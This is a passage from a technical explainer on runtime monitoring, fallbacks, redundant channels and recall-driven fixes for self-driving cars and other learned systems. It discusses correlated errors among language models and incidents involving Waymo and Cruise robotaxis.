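"Lost" means the tracker is following a person within 30 metres ahead but the latest image contains no matching box. "Found" means a new box matches that person. G stands for "at every moment", the arrow for "if … then", and F[0, 0.3 s] for "at some moment in the next 0.3 seconds". If no matching box appears in that time, the monitor raises an alarm.

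For the woman in the glare, the alarm would come after 0.3 seconds. Her estimated position left the car's path only after about half a second, so the alarm would be early enough for the planner to keep braking.

Unlike an unfamiliarity score, a temporal rule gives a definite result that engineers can trace to a safety requirement. But a rule can refer only to signals that the car has. For example, a monitor can't check the requirement "Brake for every person in the road" without its own way of finding people.

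### What the FAME figure measures

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) built a runtime monitor using a method called FAME. Engineers write safety requirements in temporal logic, and a tool turns them into a small program that monitors the learned component. In their experiment, the system had to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead, with a confidence above 0.8, in at least 90 percent of images. The monitor used less than 0.1 percent as much processing time as the detector.

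The monitor was tested with an existing detector, YOLOv4, in the CARLA driving simulator. In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms. Another 100 scenarios contained rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector broke the requirement in 31 of these, and the monitor caught 29 of the 31.

The figure therefore describes violations of one rule in one simulator, not accidents or all the detector's errors. With only 31 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 79 to 99 percent. The figure also counts each detected violation equally, although some were much more dangerous than others. In one, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian on the sidewalk, and the detector became less confident for three images but didn't lose him. In another, the detector missed a nearby pedestrian for 12 consecutive images because of glare.

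Yang and Wang used the same rule to define a failure and to build the monitor, which favours a high score and makes the two misses informative. In both, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, so the monitor had no pedestrian to apply the rule to. Yang and Wang propose an extra rule that the detector must never label a true pedestrian as a "statue". That rule can work in a simulator, which has the true labels, but a car on the road does not have them.

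Although the detector raised no false alarms in ordinary runs, Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could be as high as 3.6 percent. They do not report a false alarm rate for the difficult runs, where false alarms seem more likely, even for the 69 in which the detector met the requirement.

### Runtime assurance

An alarm is useful only if something acts on it. In runtime assurance, a simple, verified controller takes over from a complex one when the system reaches a set boundary. ASTM standard F3269 describes such an architecture for aircraft. The architecture treats every output of the AI component as untrusted, even when the inputs are sound. A conventional program, certified separately, monitors the component and switches control to the simpler controller.

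The boundary has to leave the simpler controller enough room to act. For example, a car might be driven by a learned planner, with a backup that can only brake, at 7 metres per second squared. If switching takes 0.2 seconds, the car needs 31 metres to stop from 70 km/h. The monitor must therefore switch when a stationary obstacle is 31 metres away, plus a margin, whatever the learned planner's output. At 40 km/h, the stopping distance is 11 metres.

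This approach is attractive because engineers don't have to understand the learned planner's errors. If the monitor, switch and backup all work, those errors can't make the car hit a stationary obstacle. But this is only true if the measured distance to the obstacle is correct. If a learned detector supplies that distance and misses a pedestrian, both the planner and the monitor fail to account for them.

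### SYSAI and R2U2

The boundary between safe and unsafe operation is harder to draw when it depends on many conditions at once. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) combines two tools for such cases. SYSAI learns where a system is safe while engineers are still verifying it, and R2U2 checks during operation whether the system is inside that region.

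The example is an unmanned aircraft taxiing down a runway in the X-Plane flight simulator. A neural network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and a simple controller then steers. SYSAI chooses a starting position and heading, runs the simulation and records the result. It uses the results to build a statistical model of untried conditions, then picks new runs near the estimated border between safe and unsafe ones. This saves time, since each run takes about three minutes. When the limit was 40 feet (12 metres) from the centre line, about half the runs succeeded, and starting left of the line worked much better than starting right of it.

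R2U2 receives these boundaries as temporal rules. One rule raises an alarm if the heading error stays above 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Others allow brief disturbances because the steering controller can absorb them.

Analysis with SYSAI also showed that the system worked well only for part of the day. The network was trained on images taken at 9 a.m. Earlier images were darker, and in the afternoon the aircraft's shadow fell on the runway. A 2024 extension by He and Schumann, *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, turns this finding into a rule that allows operation only from 9:00 to 14:30. The rule seems too permissive, because the paper also reports that performance drops after 14:00.

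SYSAI simulated dirt on the lens by placing a black square at different points in the image and mapped where it caused trouble. Dirt was dangerous near the horizon or close to the front wheel but made little difference in many other places. The R2U2 monitor can therefore ignore most specks instead of shutting the system down for all of them. The 2024 version had two networks, one with better overall performance and one less sensitive to dirt. If a speck appears in a critical area, the monitor switches to the less sensitive network. If neither network meets the requirements, it switches to a conventional backup. Another rule prevents it from switching back and forth too often.

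He and her colleagues intend the monitor for use on board an aircraft, but both papers report only simulated taxiing. Neither gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate. Several of the rules also rely on the network's outputs, so if the network reports that a drifting aircraft is centred, a limit on the reported deviation will not trigger an alarm.

### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if the condition it detects is rare. Suppose 1 case in 10,000 is off-nominal, and a monitor detects 95 percent of those cases but also raises a false alarm in 1 percent of normal ones. The table shows the expected results for a million cases.

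| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-nominal | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Normal | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

About one in 106 alarms is correct (95 of 10,094). If each case is one camera image and the camera takes ten per second, the monitor will raise about 360 false alarms an hour.

Better detection hardly changes this. Even if a monitor caught all 100 off-nominal cases, only one in 101 alarms would be correct. To make half the alarms correct, engineers would have to reduce false alarms to about 1 in 10,000 normal cases. The assumed 95 percent detection rate is also optimistic for unfamiliar inputs. At the 4.9 percent that *TERMon* reports, only about one alarm in 2,000 would be correct.

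The share of alarms that are correct also depends on where the car is. In a place where 10 percent of cases are off-nominal, 91 percent of alarms from the monitor with 95 percent detection would be correct. Engineers can therefore give an alarm more weight in conditions they already know are difficult.

Whether one correct alarm in 106 is acceptable depends on how the system responds to each alarm. Saving the images for engineers to examine takes few resources, and slowing down slightly may be tolerable, but braking hard for 105 false alarms is not.

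### Time for a useful alarm

A correct alarm can also come too late. If trouble begins when a person is d metres ahead, the car travels at speed v, brakes at rate a and takes r seconds to respond to an alarm, the monitor has to raise it within

t = (d − v²/2a)/v − r.

If the vehicle is travelling at 70 km/h, is 78 metres from the person and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the first term is 2.6 seconds. The monitor then has 2.4 seconds if an automatic response takes 0.2 seconds, but only 0.6 seconds if a driver has to respond and needs two seconds to react.

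At 30 metres, the first term falls to 0.15 seconds. The earlier rule, which waits 0.3 seconds for a lost person to reappear, would then leave too little time for the car to stop completely unless it was already braking. At 45 km/h, the first term is 1.5 seconds, so the same rule would work. Engineers therefore have to adapt the rule to the car's speed.

One remedy for false alarms is to collect evidence over many images. Unfamiliar conditions often persist, so even a weak monitor can detect them eventually. A monitor with *TERMon*'s rates would flag about 10 of 1,000 ordinary images and about 49 of 1,000 unfamiliar ones, a clear difference if the errors are independent. However, at ten images per second, collecting 1,000 images takes 100 seconds, which is fast enough for gathering dusk but too slow for a person stepping off the kerb. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance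 of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore calls for detecting both single unfamiliar inputs and gradual shifts in the data.

### Anomalies and near misses

An alarm that comes too late to protect one car may still help protect others. Dietterich proposes that organisations count anomalies and near misses, since both can reveal a new failure mode before anyone gets hurt. For known hazards, designers can define a safety margin and record every time the system enters it, for example by coming too close to another object or braking very hard.

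Some near misses leave no such trace. Dietterich gives the example of a car that must stay at least two metres from pedestrians. If a pedestrian sees it coming and jumps away, the car measures more than two metres and records no problem, although it would have broken the rule if she had stayed still. To find such cases, the software has to estimate what would have happened if she had not reacted. Dietterich considers anomaly detection methods mature, but says that methods for detecting these "counterfactual" near misses still need to be developed.

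### Waymo's flooded-road recall

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an unoccupied Waymo driverless taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit on 20 April 2026. It detected water that might be impassable but continued at reduced speed. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* describes what appears to be the same event but dates it a day later, and reports that floodwater in San Antonio carried the car away. The recall, filed in May, covered 3,791 driving systems.

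Waymo says that on faster roads, a car with the defect "may slow but not stop" after detecting such a lane. The filing does not explain why. Slowing down is a reasonable response to water that may be only a puddle, but it helps only if the car uses the extra time to find out how deep the water is. A temporal rule could have required the car to stop before the water unless it had established that the lane was passable.

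As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive, in effect tightening the check on the ODD. The final remedy was still in development as of 11 May, according to NHTSA's letter *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

On 20 May, a sudden storm flooded streets in Atlanta and trapped another unoccupied car. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that, according to Waymo, this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning and before the company's own triggers took effect. The cars' own perception was not a reliable second check either. In AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), a passenger says her Waymo drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Waymo did not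 answer the newspaper's question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main, which no weather check would predict. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that the company had suspended service in six American cities within days.

Stopping for every flooded lane would instead block traffic. FOX 7 Austin also reports that a Waymo car blocked traffic in Austin in early May, apparently because of water on the road, while witnesses said that human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several of the company's cars caused traffic jams there in November because they could not get through flooded streets. To avoid both driving into deep water and stopping for shallow water, a car would have to judge the depth while it still had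 room to stop.

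## Do fallbacks, second models and human operators catch the failures?

A monitor's alarm helps only if the backup that takes over performs better than the component it replaces. The backup may be a second detector, an automatic stop, or a remote operator watching the car's camera feeds. Safety cases often calculate the probability that both the main function and its backup fail by multiplying their individual failure probabilities. This is correct only if the two fail independently, but they often share a cause of failure.

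### Two channels and the beta factor

Suppose engineers add a second detection channel to the emergency braking system, and the car brakes if either channel reports a person. Each channel misses one person in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same person once in a million encounters.

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's misses have a cause that defeats both, such as heavy rain or a fault in a computer they share. Engineers call these common-cause failures, and the beta factor, β, is the share of a channel's failures that have a common cause. If p is the failure probability of each channel, then

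P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 10⁻³ and β = 0.1, the first term is 10⁻⁴ and the second is about 8 × 10⁻⁷. The two channels therefore fail together about once in 10,000 encounters, 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Even with β = 0.01, joint failures are 11 times as frequent as they would be under independence.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both of two channels fail | All of three channels fail |
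|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 percent | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 percent | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |

A third channel hardly helps in this model, because the model assumes that a common cause makes every channel fail. This assumption is too pessimistic for some causes, since rain that blinds a camera and a lidar may leave a radar working. More detailed models allow for this, but they require data on how often two channels fail together and how often three do.

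The functional safety standard IEC 61508 includes a method for estimating β for hardware. To estimate it for two learned detectors, engineers would have to run both on the same encounters and count the people both miss. By the 3/n rule, they would need three million encounters without a joint miss to support the figure of 10⁻⁶, which assumes the detectors fail independently. Butler and Finelli described the same difficulty for separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

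In a three-sensor calculation, Werling and colleagues put the chance of two sensors failing together at about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. A small beta factor would raise this chance too. If a tenth of the best sensor's misses coincided with another sensor's miss for a shared reason, it would be at least 10⁻⁴, about nine times as high.

Using different kinds of sensor protects against some shared causes of failure better than others. Sunlight that blinds a camera doesn't affect a radar. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that software can freeze or delay data from any sensor before the car combines them. Poor calibration can also make the camera and radar place the same person in different spots, because the car's record of where a sensor points is wrong. The car can't resolve this by relying on the healthier sensor, because both appear healthy.

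### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. The method assumes that people who work apart make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes an experiment that tested this assumption. In the experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the task with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it.

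Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests. Twenty-three programs, including six that never failed, succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. Based on the published failure rates, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times if their failures had been independent. This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

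About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically equivalent but not at the limited precision the program used. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line but forgot one of the two possible arrangements. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis turned up at both universities, so using two universities didn't help. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

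The experiment covered one short program, and the paper leaves open whether the result extends to others. It concludes only that voting may be less reliable than a calculation assuming independent failures predicts, not that voting is useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. They tried 69 combinations of agent, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Across a million tests, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. Most of the faulty programs had trouble with the same geometry problem, which was to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is enormous when the points are almost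 in a line, even though a small circle would contain them.

Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three failed 131 times. The gain came largely from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the individual failures. Two sound programs can outvote a bad one, but voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three share, and the worst groups still failed 419 times. Voting is therefore good protection against accidentally picking a poor program. A team able to run the million tests in advance could have done better by choosing one of the 27 programs that never failed.

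### Learned models that make the same mistakes

Two models trained on much the same data have even more in common than two programmers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

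The random baseline makes the correlation look larger than it is, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract even unrelated models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this with 38 models. For each pair, it estimated how tempting each wrong answer was from the errors of the other 36. After this correction, most groups of pairs averaged between about 0.09 and 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum possible agreement. The models therefore share more errors than tempting answers explain, but the excess is much smaller than the raw figures suggest.

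Shared errors limit how much a panel of models can add. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models that judged the work of other systems, and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of two judges. If every pair of n judges has correlation ρ, the panel carries as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For ten judges this gives 3.5, which is the figure Hossain and colleagues report. A hundred judges would be worth only 4.6, and no number of them would be worth more than 4.8.

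A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5 percent correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, from which the paper infers that the models collectively know the answers. That inference is weak because, if each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7 percent of the time.

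Unanimous answers can also be wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight candidate answers to each question in three sets of medical questions. All eight agreed on more than half of the questions, and between 13 and 22 percent of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a harder set, 79 percent of the unanimous answers were wrong. A system that treats agreement as confidence would have accepted all of these wrong answers without a warning.

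The same problem affects a model that checks another model's work. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, and marked other models' answers as correct when they matched the judge's own. The judges overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company, because wrong answers counted as correct when the judge had made the same mistake.

Object detectors raise a further difficulty, because they can agree on one person in an image and disagree on the next. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes a measure that divides the number of errors all the detectors share in an image by the number of objects in it, averages the result over all images and subtracts the average from one. Suppose 1,000 images each show one pedestrian, and two detectors each miss 50 pedestrians, including 30 that both miss. If they share no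 other errors, the measure is 0.97. A car that brakes when either detector reports a person would brake for 97 percent of the pedestrians. But it would also brake for every false detection by either detector, and the measure doesn't count false detections that only one of them makes.

### Which differences help

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured which differences between programs written by language models make their failures more independent. They had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five programming languages, with three kinds of prompt. They then had groups of three or five programs vote, and compared the gain in reliability with the gain expected if the programs failed independently.

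| What the programs in a group of five had in common | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|
| The same model | 24 percent |
| The same programming language | 37 percent |
| The same kind of prompt | 42 percent |
| None of these by design | 44 percent |

Asking one model for an unconventional solution thus helps very little. Using several models is better, but still achieves less than half of the possible gain. The programs also failed together more often on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, which are where a backup matters most.

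It's less clear whether better models fail more independently. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models' failure patterns differed more from those of other models. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to share wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. The studies used different tasks and measures, and neither can settle the question for a particular system, so a team has to test the models it plans to combine.

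Outward differences between models are a poor guide to which ones to choose. Tieman and Markou measured how differently models write by compressing their answers to open-ended questions with an ordinary file-compression program. Two answers share patterns of wording and structure if they compress to a much smaller total size together than separately. After correcting for how often each character occurs, they found that the pairs of models that differed most on this measure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs that differed least. Pairs whose answers differed more in meaning showed no such reduction. The association with writing differences is fairly weak, and it doesn't show that making a model write differently would make its errors more independent.

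Agreement between models is more useful when their errors differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that a consensus of separately trained models can select correct answers better than a model trained to score reasoning, and identifies low correlation between the models' errors as the decisive condition.

A backup that uses different information can be more useful than a second opinion on the same information. In *Unanimously Wrong*, telling the models to argue against their 746 unanimous answers changed none of them. Retrieving documents with contrary evidence overturned between 14 and 26.5 percent of the wrong answers and between 3.3 and 5.5 percent of the correct ones. If 134 of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong, and the evidence overturns 20 percent of the wrong ones and 4 percent of the correct ones, it overturns about 27 wrong answers and 35 correct ones. In that case, a reversal is a good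 reason to refer the question to a person, but not to accept the new answer.

For the pedestrian detector, a second network trained on the same images would fail in most of the same situations as the first, even if its design were different. Training it on a separately collected dataset should help more, and a radar should help even more in darkness. Engineers would still need to count the pedestrians that both detectors miss.

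### Fallbacks that cause harm

A fallback is supposed to be safe because it is simple. A driverless taxi's fallback is typically to stop or pull over, with the aim of reaching what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. But even a simple manoeuvre is safe only in some situations, and the car has to recognise whether it is in one of them.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but also hit her, and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to about 7 mph (11 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

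Cruise said in a recall filing the following month that its collision detection software had wrongly registered a side impact. Moving out of traffic after a minor side impact is sensible because a stopped car in a live lane may cause another crash. The recall covered 950 cars, and Cruise said the corrected software would have kept the taxi where it was.

The steering and motor carried out the manoeuvre as commanded, so the car would have passed a test of whether it could pull over. The fallback was dangerous because it relied on the car's own assessment of what had just happened, which didn't include a person under the car. In beta-factor terms, this was a common-cause failure, because one error defeated both the main function and its backup. Runtime assurance has the same weakness if both controllers use the same measurements.

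Engineers can look for such cases by writing down what has to be true for each fallback to be safe.

| Fallback | What has to be true | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | Traffic behind has room to stop | A collision from behind |
| Stay in the lane | Nobody urgently needs the road | A blocked fire engine or a traffic jam |
| Pull over | Nobody is under the car or in its way | The car runs over or drags someone |
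| Hand over to the driver | She is watching and has time to react | Nobody controls the car |
| Ask a remote agent | Someone answers in time, and correctly | A long wait or a wrong instruction |

A rule that the car must never move after a collision would have protected the woman in San Francisco, but it would leave cars stopped in active lanes after every scrape. A stopped car can also need human help. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reviews incidents in which first responders had to contact a stopped car's remote staff or disable its self-driving system by hand. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. In his view, a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not arguably shouldn't count as able to manage without a driver.

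### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker before it moves. During the power cut, many cars sent these requests at about the same time, and Waymo says the resulting backlog delayed responses and added to the congestion.

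Fortune reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections and others had to swerve around them. One resident counted five Waymo cars crowding the intersection outside his home. Waymo paused its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 20 remote agents can each clear two requests a minute, or 40 in total. On a normal day, 20 requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. During a power cut, 80 arrive each minute, so the queue grows by 40 a minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait ten minutes. If arrivals then fall back to 20 a minute, the agents still need 20 minutes to clear the queue.

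Requests on a normal day don't show how many could arrive together during a power cut. If 1,000 cars each ask for help about once in 50 minutes, independently of one another, more than 40 requests arrive in the same minute only about once a month, so the agents seem to have ample spare capacity. A power cut is a common cause of requests because it gives all the cars the same reason to ask for help. Delays can also lead to more requests, because waiting cars block other cars, some of which then need help too. Smith noticed in images from that Saturday that some Waymo cars were blocking others, and he suggests that agents may have to free particular cars first instead of treating each request separately.

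Smith wrote before Waymo published its explanation, and he called his ideas about the cause speculation. He considered whether the queue was overloaded, whether the outage had cut wireless communications, or whether the cars had rejected the advice they received. Waymo's account supports the first explanation but gives no figures for requests, staff or waiting times.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. He asked what would happen in an earthquake. Waymo emphasises the unusual scale of the outage. Both descriptions can be true, but Koopman's criticism is hard to dismiss, because a city-wide power cut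 is rare but foreseeable, and Waymo chose the ratio of cars to staff.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was small, and is now adapting them to its current scale. It plans to give the cars more information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively, and to improve its emergency procedures. Fewer requests will shorten the queue but also mean fewer human checks, so the change is safe only if the cars were usually right when they requested confirmation.

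Another option is to give each operator more requests. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which compared ways of guiding automated cars past road works remotely, found that an operator can handle several at once, within limits. But its operators were alert and rested, and a power cut may begin at the end of a shift, when operators may be tired.

### The wrong answer in Austin

A prompt answer can also be a problem. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of an undivided road. The day was clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

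A Waymo car sent its remote assistance service the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past a school bus while its stop arms were still extended. Six vehicles in all passed the bus, and none crashed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary report does not explain why the agent answered "No".

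Here the car had already done the right thing and the human check reversed it, so this failure differed from the software defect that Waymo had recalled its cars for in December. If a car always follows the agent's answer, the result can be no more reliable than the agent, however good the car's own detection is. For example, if the car is right about school buses 99 percent of the time when it asks, and the agent is right 98 percent of the time, asking doubles the errors from one in 100 to two in 100.

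The wording of the question may also matter. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off, so the car could not compare the answer with what it had specifically detected. *When Stopping Fails* recommends a formal language for remote guidance that a car can interpret unambiguously. Asking about the bus and the lights separately would at least have shown which one the agent disagreed about.

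In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said of the Austin incidents in general that none had led to a collision and that he was confident the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning, which fits his point that people often break this rule. Neither that count nor Waymo's statement shows how often remote agents make mistakes.

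Wrongly telling a car to go is much more dangerous than wrongly telling it to stay, because the car may hit a child rather than lose a minute. Waymo could therefore let one agent keep a car waiting but require two to send it past a vehicle that looks like a school bus. If each agent is wrong once in 100 answers, two independent agents would both be wrong once in 10,000. But they would be watching the same video, so a misleading picture could easily lead both to the same mistake. And if every request needed two of the 20 agents in the earlier example, they could clear only 20 requests a minute, which is the rate at which requests arrive on a normal day.

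## Do failures found in service get fixed?

When a failure gets past the monitors, the backups and the remote agents, engineers can still find out why it happened and change the system so that it doesn't happen again. Manufacturers organise this work as a loop of four steps: reporting, root-cause analysis, correction and verification.

### The corrective-action loop

Suppose a car with the emergency braking system brakes late for a wheelchair user. Somebody reports the event, with the camera images, the software version and the conditions. The engineers then look for the root cause. They may suspect that the training images contained no wheelchairs, but poor light could also explain the late braking. To tell which is the cause, they can test the detector on wheelchair users in good light and on other people in the same poor light. Depending on the results, they might collect new images and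 retrain the network, or restrict the system to daylight.

To verify the correction, the engineers have to show that the failure is gone and that they haven't introduced another. Replaying the original recording is not enough, because the retrained network may have learned only that scene. By the 3/n rule, they need about 300 separate encounters without a miss to be 95 percent confident that the detector now misses fewer than 1 percent of wheelchair users. They also have to repeat the old tests, since retraining can change the detector's output for everyone else. They then go back to reports from the road, because they may have found only one of several causes.

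In the United States, a manufacturer has to file a recall even if it has already corrected the defect. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* reports that Waymo's cars had at least seven low-speed crashes with chains, gates and similar barriers between 2022 and 2024. The company finished updating the software in late December 2024 but filed the recall in May 2025. The date of a software recall is therefore not a reliable indication of when the manufacturer updated the cars.

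### Reliability growth

If the loop works, failures should become rarer as a fleet accumulates miles. In the 1960s J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed that the failures of several products under development followed a similar curve. Larry Crow, a statistician working for the US Army, later turned the curve into a statistical model:

N(t) = λt^β,

where N(t) is the expected number of failures after t miles, λ sets the scale, and β describes the trend. If β is 1, failures keep arriving at the same rate. Below 1 they become rarer, and above 1 they become more frequent. The current rate is the slope of the curve, λβt^(β−1).

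Suppose a hypothetical fleet has 10 failures in its first million miles and 20 by four million. With t in millions of miles, the first figure gives λ = 10, and the second gives 10 × 4^β = 20, so β = 0.5. The failure rate at four million miles is 10 × 0.5 × 4^(−0.5) = 2.5 per million miles, half the average of 5 since the start. If the trend continues, the next ten failures will take another five million miles.

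The curve flattens because failures with common triggers usually appear first. Once engineers fix those, the remaining failures have rarer triggers and so take longer to appear.

The model assumes that operating conditions stay the same. A fleet that moves from quiet suburbs to freeways encounters new triggers, and its suburban record does little to predict them. The model also assumes that corrections add no new faults, which is doubtful for any large program and more so for one with learned components. The school-bus defect in Waymo's cars, for example, first appeared after a software update. Finally, the model assumes that failures occur independently. Even if they do, 20 failures are too few for a precise estimate of β. The 95 percent confidence interval for an estimate of 0.5 runs from about 0.3 to 0.75.

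### Waymo's freeway construction zones

Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven into closed freeway lanes, and the company has tried more than once to correct the problem. Waymo began freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The dates below up to the end of June come from the amended recall report Waymo sent to NHTSA in July 2026. The October and November event counts come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which cites the documents for the later recall.

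| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car passes a ramp closure sign and enters a planned construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more events of the same kind occur in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
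| 19 May | Waymo's safety committee meets and restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 June | Waymo starts to install new software |
| 25 June | Cars begin to return to freeways |
| 29 June | Every driverless car has the new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more events occur in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more events occur |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspends freeway rides elsewhere |
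| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall |

After the April events, Waymo introduced changes that included "improved awareness and response to freeway closures". Those events had all begun when a car passed a sign at a ramp. In May, the cars were already on the freeway and drove between the cones beside a closed lane. The changes may have worked for closed ramps but not for cars already on the freeway. Engineers who correct only the trigger they have seen are likely to see later failures with other triggers.

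Waymo attributed the 13 events of April and May to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Fixing the first problem means changing the software's priorities, and fixing the second means improving its perception. Waymo doesn't say how many events had each cause, so an outsider cannot tell which correction mattered more.

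In an earlier version of its report, submitted to NHTSA on 17 June, Waymo promised new operating procedures and software that would help cars avoid construction zones and detect when they were inside one. The July version is more specific. The new software recognises zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also improved its information on planned closures and made more help available from remote agents. Slowing down is a sensible fallback because the software doesn't have to confirm that the car is in a construction zone, but it must still detect that the car may be in one.

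The report does not describe how Waymo tested the remedy. The first cars returned to freeways nine days after installation began. Suppose that cars with the old software had entered one closure in 50. To show with 95 percent confidence that the new software's rate was below one in 500, Waymo would have needed its cars to encounter about 1,500 closures without entering any. It could have collected many of these encounters in simulation or with a person behind the wheel, but the public record doesn't show whether it did.

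On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes the state's Department of Motor Vehicles as calling the repeated entries an "imminent hazard to public safety", because construction zones contain workers and equipment. The department's ban remains in force until Waymo demonstrates effective corrections, and this time someone outside the company will check that they work. CBS News reports that the department will review evidence that the cars can respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations before it decides whether they may return.

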